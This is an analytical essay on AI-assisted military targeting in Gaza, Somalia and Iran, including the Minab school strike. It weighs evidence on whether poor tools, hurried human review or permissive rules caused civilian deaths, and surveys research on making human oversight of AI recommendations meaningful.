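Four of the officers said Lavender had flagged about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged the system right in about 90 percent of cases. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt its lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, they only had to check that the person was male, which they could do by listening to a voice on the phone, because the army assumed neither group had women in its military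 wing.

The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. He said he spent about that long on each target, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Expected civilian harm still had to be examined afterwards, so the 20 seconds covered only the identity check. Kahn and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the claim as one about having seconds to decide on a strike.

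B. was quick because the army had asked him an easy question. He was probably not just short of time. By his own numbers, sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, although he may have had plenty of other work. More time on the same question wouldn't have caught the mistake he considered most common, a militant giving his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

The 90 percent figure is the share of flagged people whom staff judged to be correctly flagged, so it already takes the base rate into account. However, it applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the list peaked at 37,000 people. At its peak, the list therefore probably included more than the 3,700 mistakes that a 10 percent error rate implies.

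The sample was also checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists had included civil defence workers in the training data. A rescue worker who was legally a civilian could therefore count as a correct result.

The account is weakest on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the sources said the approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the two periods barely overlapped. Another source said the list of people to track did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. B. spoke of thousands of people killed, but there is no way to tell from the article how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

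### The military's reply

The military told +972 that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In its official description, last updated on 19 October 2026, the military adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and that an operational commander then decides on each strike after assessing its expected harm. It says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target, and calls claims that they select targets autonomously "completely false".

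Nearly all of this describes what the procedures require. The military gives no figures for how long analysts took, how many suggestions they rejected or how often they broke the rules. Written procedures are some evidence of practice, because soldiers follow many of them, but weaker evidence for the first weeks of a war in which orders were changing. The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott also noted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure.

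Elliott tried to estimate whether lawyers could keep up with the strikes. Israel announced 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were available at any time and doubted that so few could review the targets diligently. His numbers give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short for a strike on a block of flats but 50 times as long as B. took. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that lawyers do not have to review every target, though it is good practice when time allows. These strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so the calculation is little evidence of how anyone reviewed those lists.

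### What the later investigations found

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Gospel and Lavender, and reported that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet the systems' suggestions. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that, at certain times, the target being male was enough corroboration.

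Even a careful commander might not have known how much of this checking had taken place. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's prediction from a human source's information. Individual analysts, however, could open the underlying evidence.

In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), Kingsley and his New York Times colleagues drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy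 and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Times investigation has its strongest evidence on the rules about civilian harm, because the reporters confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters.

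A second order, the following night, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the command removed that limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and said its forces had followed the law. +972's sources had reported much the same limits, 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so this part of the account no longer depends on a few anonymous officers.

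### Can both accounts be true?

Both accounts can be true to a large extent. A database can hold scores, so both descriptions of Lavender may be accurate. The military's written procedure may have required independent verification while some units skipped it, which would fit well with the differences that Kingsley's sources describe. The official description requires the analyst to examine the basis for the identification. Checking that the target was male does not meet that requirement, though an army could claim that it was an independent examination because an analyst listened to a call and could reject the target.

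The two sides still disagree about whether adopting Lavender's lists was authorised. The six officers said the authorisation came from above, while the military says its regulations never allowed this. Both accounts can be true only if commanders gave permission informally, or at a level that did not change the written procedure. The army's message logs from late October 2023 might settle the question.

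The newspapers' findings make the +972 account more credible, though the sources' anonymity makes it impossible to know whether the same officers spoke to several reporters. Some of the testimony also reflects badly on the officers who gave it, and two of them do not sound as if they were trying to discredit the software. B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer admitted adding about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

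Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement. They cite the Post, whose range of three minutes to five hours for reviews is good evidence that not every review took seconds. But the same investigation reports that at certain times reviewers checked only that the target was male, and that some cases had no corroboration, so it supports the +972 account for part of the war. The two explanations are also compatible, because reviewers will need only seconds if commanders decide that a score plus a male voice is enough.

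### A poor tool, hurried reviewers or permissive rules

Three things could have led to civilian deaths in these strikes. Lavender may have flagged the wrong people, reviewers may have lacked the time to notice, or commanders may have allowed many bystanders to die alongside each target. To separate these causes, suppose an army bombs 1,000 flagged people at home, each with ten civilians in the house (an example one of the officers gave), and everyone inside dies. If 10 percent of the flags are wrong, the strikes kill 10,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly flagged people, or 10,100 civilians in total. Perfect reviewers would stop the 100 mistaken strikes and save 1,100 of those lives, but the other 9,000 civilians would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

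Even if 30 percent of the flags were wrong, perfect reviewers would prevent only about a third of the deaths. So unless Lavender was much less accurate than its users said, the rules on civilian harm probably mattered more than identity checks in strikes of this kind. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning".

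That excuses the software too much. B. said that the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and did not know who they were. Without a tool to name them, permission to kill 20 civilians alongside each one would have applied to far fewer strikes. Sebastian Ben Daniel's opinion piece for +972, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), centres on this point. He argues that the law treats each attack separately, so a human signature on each reveals little about the killing as a whole. He is right that reviewing single strikes can't show whether the total harm is unacceptable. His claim that the campaign was impossible without AI is harder to establish, because after Israel used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, its leaders might have kept bombing with worse information.

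The evidence that time pressure affected review is mixed. Several officers described constant pressure for more targets, and five told the Times that superiors encouraged many officers to propose a set number each day. But the Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. If 100 of them had been on duty at a time and had done only this work, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about eight days. They had other work, so this is only a rough indication that the shortage of time was partly a decision about priorities. One intelligence officer gave +972 a similar account, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that he accepted the risk of attacking by mistake.

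The tool used to estimate how many civilians were in a building may have done more damage than Lavender. According to Kingsley, intelligence officers routinely based these estimates on phone activity in the surrounding area. They divided Gaza into 620 sectors, worked out what share of residents had left each one, and assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying that it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, and most of the neighbourhood had since left, so the estimate would have been only a few people. Two surviving brothers said that 52 relatives were inside and that at least 42 died. With an estimate that low, the strike might have been allowed under a limit of five civilians as easily as under a limit of 20.

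The military could distinguish these explanations with records that it holds or ought to hold.

| Explanation | Records needed | What they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tool | The hand-checked sample and its criteria; the log of threshold changes | The error rate at each threshold |
| Hurried reviewers | When analysts opened and closed each file, what they looked at and what they rejected | Whether more time led them to catch more wrong targets |
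| Permissive rules | Dated orders; expected and actual civilian deaths for each strike | Whether deaths per strike fell when the limits did |

The male check could also provide an estimate of Lavender's error rate, if anyone recorded the results. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake. Because the system looked for people who resembled known fighters, it probably flagged at least as many men wrongly as women. Doubling the share of women would therefore give a rough minimum for the error rate. If 4 percent of the flagged people were women, at least 8 percent of the flags would be wrong.

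The changes to the limits in November and January could help test the third explanation, but Israel was also saving ammunition and much of the population had moved, which makes the effect of the limits hard to isolate. Some of the necessary records may not exist. Eleven officers told the Times that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the army had little way of knowing whether its estimates were accurate.

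### What has come out since

Most of the newer evidence concerns the scale of the campaign. An Associated Press investigation based on internal company information, carried by Fortune (2025), found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack. This shows how quickly the military adopted commercial AI, but not what analysts did with the output. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. The death toll can't distinguish between the three explanations either, and the two sides still disagree about how many of the dead were fighters.

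In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered a documentary at the Venice film festival called *NAZA*, the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. The Guardian, which produced the film, released it free online on 7 December, and the military disputed its allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

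The film's 24 witnesses are stronger evidence than the article's six, but Abraham worked on both projects, so the film does not independently confirm the article. His emphasis has also changed. In 2024 he wrote mainly about a machine that officers hardly questioned. Introducing the film in *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act", which is much more consistent with permissive rules than with a poor tool or tired reviewers.

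## What do Maven's record and the Minab school strike show about human checks?

Civilian deaths from American air strikes in Somalia more than tripled after Project Maven's software arrived there. As in Gaza, looser rules could instead explain the rise, and the military holds most of the records that could show whether the rules or the software caused it. In Iran, where American forces used Maven on a much larger scale, journalists and investigators have reconstructed how one mistaken target, a primary school, passed every check.

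### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia during the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson's book, the Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi wrote the study for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The strike and casualty numbers below are from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). I added the deaths per strike and the last column.

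| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19, but it may be due to chance. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the 153 later ones is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least as wide as the one between one in seven and one in five would still occur about a quarter of the time.

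In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let US forces kill anyone they judged to be a member of the insurgent group Al Shabaab, and required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. For most of the Obama years, US forces could target suspected members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Earlier policy had also required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. With these new powers, US forces would probably have launched more strikes, at more risk to civilians, even without Maven.

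The new rules also took effect during Shabibi's "before" period, which makes the comparison less clear. If the rules caused the rise, strikes and deaths should already have increased between March and December 2017, while any effect of Maven should appear only later. Nine months of strikes in one country may be too few to tell.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the software's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. His main finding is that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduces harm, which is narrower than the Intercept's headline suggests. That finding seems right, but the data can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused.

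The figures also don't rule out the software as a contributor to the 35 deaths associated with the extra strikes. A tool that finds more targets lets a force strike more often, so Maven could have caused part of that increase. Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

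### A van in Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on three farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a man named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

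If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then judged, in the middle of a raid, that it was a threat. The detection would count as a success in a test of accuracy. Yet without it, the helicopters would probably never have fired on the three men. A commander with troops on the ground has good reason to want to know about a nearby vehicle, but knowing about it forces a decision he would not otherwise have faced, at a moment when he can find out very little.

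Accuracy was a problem in Maven's early years. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. The models have changed since then, and better ones would presumably make fewer such errors. But they would not have helped at Barisha. They would not have helped in Iran either, because the school had stood in the same place for years and could be found without computer vision.

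### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, compared with the 36 an hour Israel announced at the start of the Gaza war.

Maven supported much of this work, including by proposing routes of attack, according to Klare. The war began four days after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. The company's model, Claude, was still part of Maven at the time and reportedly helped staff work through the intelligence. The main accounts of the school strike concern Maven and the records it relied on, not Claude.

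Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, confirmed in a video message that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports he also stressed that humans always make the final decision on targets. Nothing published about the school contradicts him, but his statement doesn't cover what those people examine before they decide.

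Planners will have chosen most of the buildings beforehand, so what matters is how long staff spent on each target while they were building the list. A thousand strikes in a day works out at one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each target.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. On the morning of 28 February, pupils were starting their school week. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) describes families racing back to the school to get their children to safety as the war began. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school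 in Iran* (2026) notes that Bellingcat investigators, who work from public video and satellite images, had already identified a US Tomahawk missile in the area.

Estimates of the number killed in the Minab school strike range from 157 to about 180. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the lowest figure, which the UN mission gave in September and which includes 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story from March, gives at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives the highest figure, about 180. The UN figure is probably the most careful, since it is the latest and the mission had months to examine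 the evidence, but nobody has published a final count.

### Where someone could have stopped the strike

The mistake began with an outdated database record. The school building had once been part of the IRGC compound. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show that it got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility in 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data, so its analysts could have corrected the label at any time in those ten years if they had had a reason to check a commercial satellite image.

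According to press reports in June, an analyst did look at the site in 2019 and wrote a note correcting the record, but did so in a software tool that had no connection to the targeting database, so the correction never reached the database. The analyst may not have known this, and only the people responsible for the two systems could have linked them. Maven makes such a gap easier to overlook because it combines many data sources on one map, which gives an officer little reason to suspect that an important one is missing.

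The military's preliminary investigation, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026), found that Central Command officers used the outdated data to create the strike's coordinates when they began preparing targets. A commander could have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target at this stage. But vetting is optional and meant for doubtful or shared sites, and a building recorded as part of a military base appears to be neither. The commander would therefore have relied on the faulty record to decide whether it needed checking. Even vetting might have missed the error if the agency had only reread its own entry.

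Two of the standard checks were also weak against this kind of error. A search of the no-strike list would have stopped the strike only if someone had entered the school as a separate site. An image recent enough for the civilian-harm estimate would have shown the walls and the play area, but the estimate covers only civilians near a target, so it could have counted none of the more than one hundred children at the school.

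In July journalists reported that staff had bypassed warnings that told them to verify the target again. Whoever received the warnings could have held the strike and asked for a new image. They also knew that the evidence might be stale, which people involved earlier may not have known. Ignoring a warning is much harder to excuse if only a few targets carried one, but if one appeared beside every old record, an officer working through a thousand targets might have seen hundreds and would soon have learned to dismiss them.

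Maven then listed the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, according to a September Bloomberg investigation that EconoTimes summarises. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the military's internal review, said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A reviewer could have opened a current image or asked for the comparison of old and new images that Albergotti's sources described. Checking the recommendation against the record would only have shown that the two matched, because Maven had used that same record.

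In 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon also set up a programme to reduce civilian harm. Its staff at the combatant commands were supposed to study where civilians lived and worked before an operation. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the programme heavily. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. These specialists start from the civilians in an area rather than a list of military sites, so theirs was perhaps the check least likely to repeat the error. These facts do not prove that the cuts caused the strike, because a full team might still have missed one building among a thousand.

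The last chance for a human check came during the attack. A Tomahawk has no pilot who could notice a playground, and although newer versions can be given a new target in flight, this only helps if somebody is watching the target and can reach the people controlling the missile. A drone over Minab that morning might have shown children and parents in the yard. The crew that launched the missiles presumably had coordinates but no view of the place, much like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot above the clouds.

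Extra checks catch fewer mistakes when they all rely on the same information. Suppose each of five checks catches a stale record four times out of five. If the checks are independent, only one stale record in 3,125 gets past all of them. If all five rely on the same database entry, the others will miss any error the first one misses, so one in five gets through. Most of the checks before the Minab strike seem to have been closer to the second case. The 2019 note and a fresh image were the main exceptions, and neither reached the person deciding.

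### How the explanation changed

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Later explanations came mostly from anonymous officials, and each added to the one before.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Where it places the failure |
|---|---|---|
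| March | Officers used outdated intelligence; Albergotti's sources blame humans, not AI | The people who kept and used the record |
| June | An analyst's 2019 note never reached the targeting database | The links between databases |
| July | Staff bypassed warnings to verify the target again | Review before the strike |
| September | Maven recommended the school, some staff relied on it too much, and harm specialists did not assess the site | A chain of failures, including overreliance on AI |

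These accounts are mostly compatible. An old record explains how the error arose, the unconnected note explains why nobody corrected it, and the warnings and the trust in Maven help explain why it survived review. The main disagreement is over how much the software mattered. Albergotti wrote in March that the initial speculation about AI had proved wrong. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis published the same month, described the matter as still open, with investigators reportedly examining both human analysis and an AI-assisted targeting system.

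Bloomberg's version deserves more weight because its sources took part in the internal review and spoke after it had gathered evidence for months. They could have had reasons to blame a tool instead of colleagues, just as the tool's supporters had reasons to protect it in March. The two versions also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Maven can recommend a school due to a human error in the record, and staff can then trust the recommendation too much.

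The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release them. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". A month later the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

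By mid-October senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon still does not appear to have published the report. Until it does, outsiders cannot check who saw which warning, how long anyone looked at the file, or what Maven displayed beside the site.

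### Was the strike unlawful?

The case that the United States failed to take feasible precautions is strong. Orenstein argues that the school had not been a military facility for a decade, and that its civilian character was visible and verifiable. In his view, failing to keep intelligence current before striking a fixed site, in an area American forces could observe, was itself a breach of Article 57. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about precautions within two weeks of the strike. The duty to take precautions binds the United States through customary law, the basis on which the claims commission held Eritrea liable for the raid on Mekele.

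The military reasons for acting fast in the first hours of a war hardly excuse a mistake about a building that had looked like a school for about ten years, though they might excuse one about a launcher that had just moved.

It is harder to determine whether anyone committed a war crime, because that depends on the person's state of mind. Senior officials have said that the United States would never deliberately target a school, and Lawfare, a legal publication, examines the legal consequences of calling the strike a mistake. An officer who honestly believes that a building is a barracks does not intend to attack a school. Many lawyers read the statute of the International Criminal Court strictly, as generally requiring intent and knowledge for a war crime, so a careless mistake is not enough. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, meaning that a person saw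 the risk and went ahead anyway.

The UN mission also took the broader view. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element. Accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quote a finding about launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one about making a civilian object the target.

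The mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and had not strayed from the compound next door. Its reasoning supports the conclusion that the planners meant to hit that building and recklessly failed to find out what it was. It does not support the claim in some coverage that the United States intentionally targeted a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, but in the published replies quoted by Gulf News, they attack the Human Rights Council and Iran and do not address the evidence about verification.

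The reported warnings could therefore matter a great deal in law. An officer who dismissed a warning that the data were old may have been aware of the risk, as recklessness requires, while one who received no warning and trusted a label on a screen may only have been negligent. The mission's finding is about a state, but a criminal court would need to identify an individual. If one person knew about the school, another saw the warning and a third approved the strike, quite possibly none of them knew enough to be guilty.

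### Humans, software or speed

There is a good argument for blaming people rather than AI for the Minab strike. The record went out of date before Project Maven existed. People failed to update it, built two systems that did not connect, bypassed the warnings and approved the strike. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade followed a similar pattern without any modern AI. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but a person had made the decision.

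None of this settles whether the software made the mistake less likely to be caught. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) grants that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. At Minab, the software would have presented an old label as a new recommendation. An officer reading a file from 2015 may think to ask whether it is still right, but the same information looks newer on a current map, ranked for a strike tomorrow.

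The usual reply to "humans, not AI", that speed removed the chance to catch the error, is unconvincing if taken literally. Three people could give each of 1,000 targets a half-hour check in about a month of ordinary working days. The building was a fixed target, and the checkers could have started with sites beside schools or homes, or with the oldest records. Software could also have compared old and new images of every target on the list. If Central Command lacked the time for this, someone had decided to use the time and the people for other things.

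A better version of the argument is about how much human work now goes into each target. Palantir's Sankar compared the 2003 and 2026 wars, and his figures allow a rough estimate. His 2003 planners, working 40 hours a week, spent 50 to 100 hours on each target. His one planner in the Iran war spent about five minutes on each, even working twelve hours every day. Most of the old hours presumably went on finding and copying data. But if only 3 percent went on analysis, the figure Cukor gave for his own analysts, that was still one and a half to three hours per target.

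These numbers are rough, since Cukor was describing different work and other people surely handled the Iran targets too. But they count against the claim that software only removes drudgery, because they imply that the time left for thinking about each target fell by a factor of at least 18. Some of the drudgery may also have been useful, because a person who spends a day assembling a file on a compound in Minab will probably look at several pictures of it.

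Even if the quality of review stays the same, a longer target list is likely to contain more errors. If one record in 500 were as misleading as the one at Minab, a list of 100 targets would usually contain no such records and a list of 1,000 would contain about two. One wrong target in a thousand is an error rate of 0.1 percent, lower than any limit an army is likely to set, but one such error at Minab killed at least 157 people. Albergotti, who rejected the idea that AI was to blame, also warned that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale.

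The explanation "humans, not AI" correctly identifies where the error came from but oversimplifies why it went uncorrected. It also tends to direct attention to an analyst who did not update a record, when it should go to the people who chose the length of the target list, made vetting optional and cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Central Command appears to have drawn a mixed lesson. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, it has tightened its procedures and is also using more AI to verify intelligence.

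## What would make human review meaningful, and how could anyone check?

B., the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name, could reject any of them, but he had little evidence to judge by except a voice on the telephone. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the time, evidence, competence and authority to reach a different answer from the machine's. Researchers have tested several ways of providing these, though mostly on civilians doing civilian tasks.

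*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. Faas's team gave groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on mistakes the AI was prone to make. The workshops are evidence of how the work feels, but not of how many errors people catch. Motivation still matters during a twelve-hour shift, and a rule that someone must check every target does not improve it.

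### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A simple remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has given an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this at Harvard in 2021, along with two other designs meant to make people think. They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

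Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more, so an army might see less benefit among the reviewers who need it most.

In a later test, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not slow them down.

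So this remedy makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. In targeting, that trade-off may still be worthwhile, as long as a disagreement leads to a hold. A stubborn reviewer who mistakes a barracks for a school then delays the commander, and a third person can settle the question.

For a fixed building, the method could be as simple as showing the reviewer a recent image without a label and asking what the place is. If this took a minute per target, 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours. A reviewer shown the school in Minab this way might well have noticed the play area. But the method doesn't help with a name that software has picked out of millions of phone records, because a reviewer can't form a first opinion about it.

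### Explanations and training

The evidence that AI explanations improve human review is weak. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and that teams did no better with them than with a plain confidence score. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time working alone, and a deliberately biased AI reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also gave an explanation that could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls may be due to chance.

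Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had better results the same year, in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than working it out. Many of the failures elsewhere probably occurred because the explanations didn't do this. If a dated photograph has an arrow labelled "Crates visible here", the reviewer can check the claim in seconds. A list of the phone habits that raised a man's score explains the program but doesn't help the reviewer find out whether he is a fighter.

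Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught people about automation bias before a simulated flight task. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so people still missed problems when the machine raised no alert. Showing people failures may work better than describing them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues with 24 engineering students, those who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

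Long experience with the underlying task also helps, but less than one might hope. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

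When the advice was bad, the most experienced readers resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got most of those cases wrong. An army that cuts experienced analysts because its software is accurate would have fewer of the people best able to catch the software's errors.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily make errors less likely. Skitka's team also compared pairs with people working alone, and found the pairs just as likely to follow a wrong instruction and to miss what the system had failed to report. Two people at one screen have the same evidence, and each may assume the other is checking it.

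To be independent, a second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer and should have some different evidence. Having different evidence matters more in a case like Minab, where, Albergotti reports, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

A headquarters that needs 63 reviewers to spend half an hour on each of a thousand cases a day would need 126 to review every case twice. It could instead reserve the second review for targets with old records or with homes and schools nearby, and for a random sample of the rest.

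### Warnings, stops and minimum times

A flag on old data is useful only if someone acts on it. Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial, so overriding them was often reasonable, but clinicians who get used to overriding trivial alerts also override important ones. At Minab, staff reportedly bypassed warnings that the target needed to be verified again.

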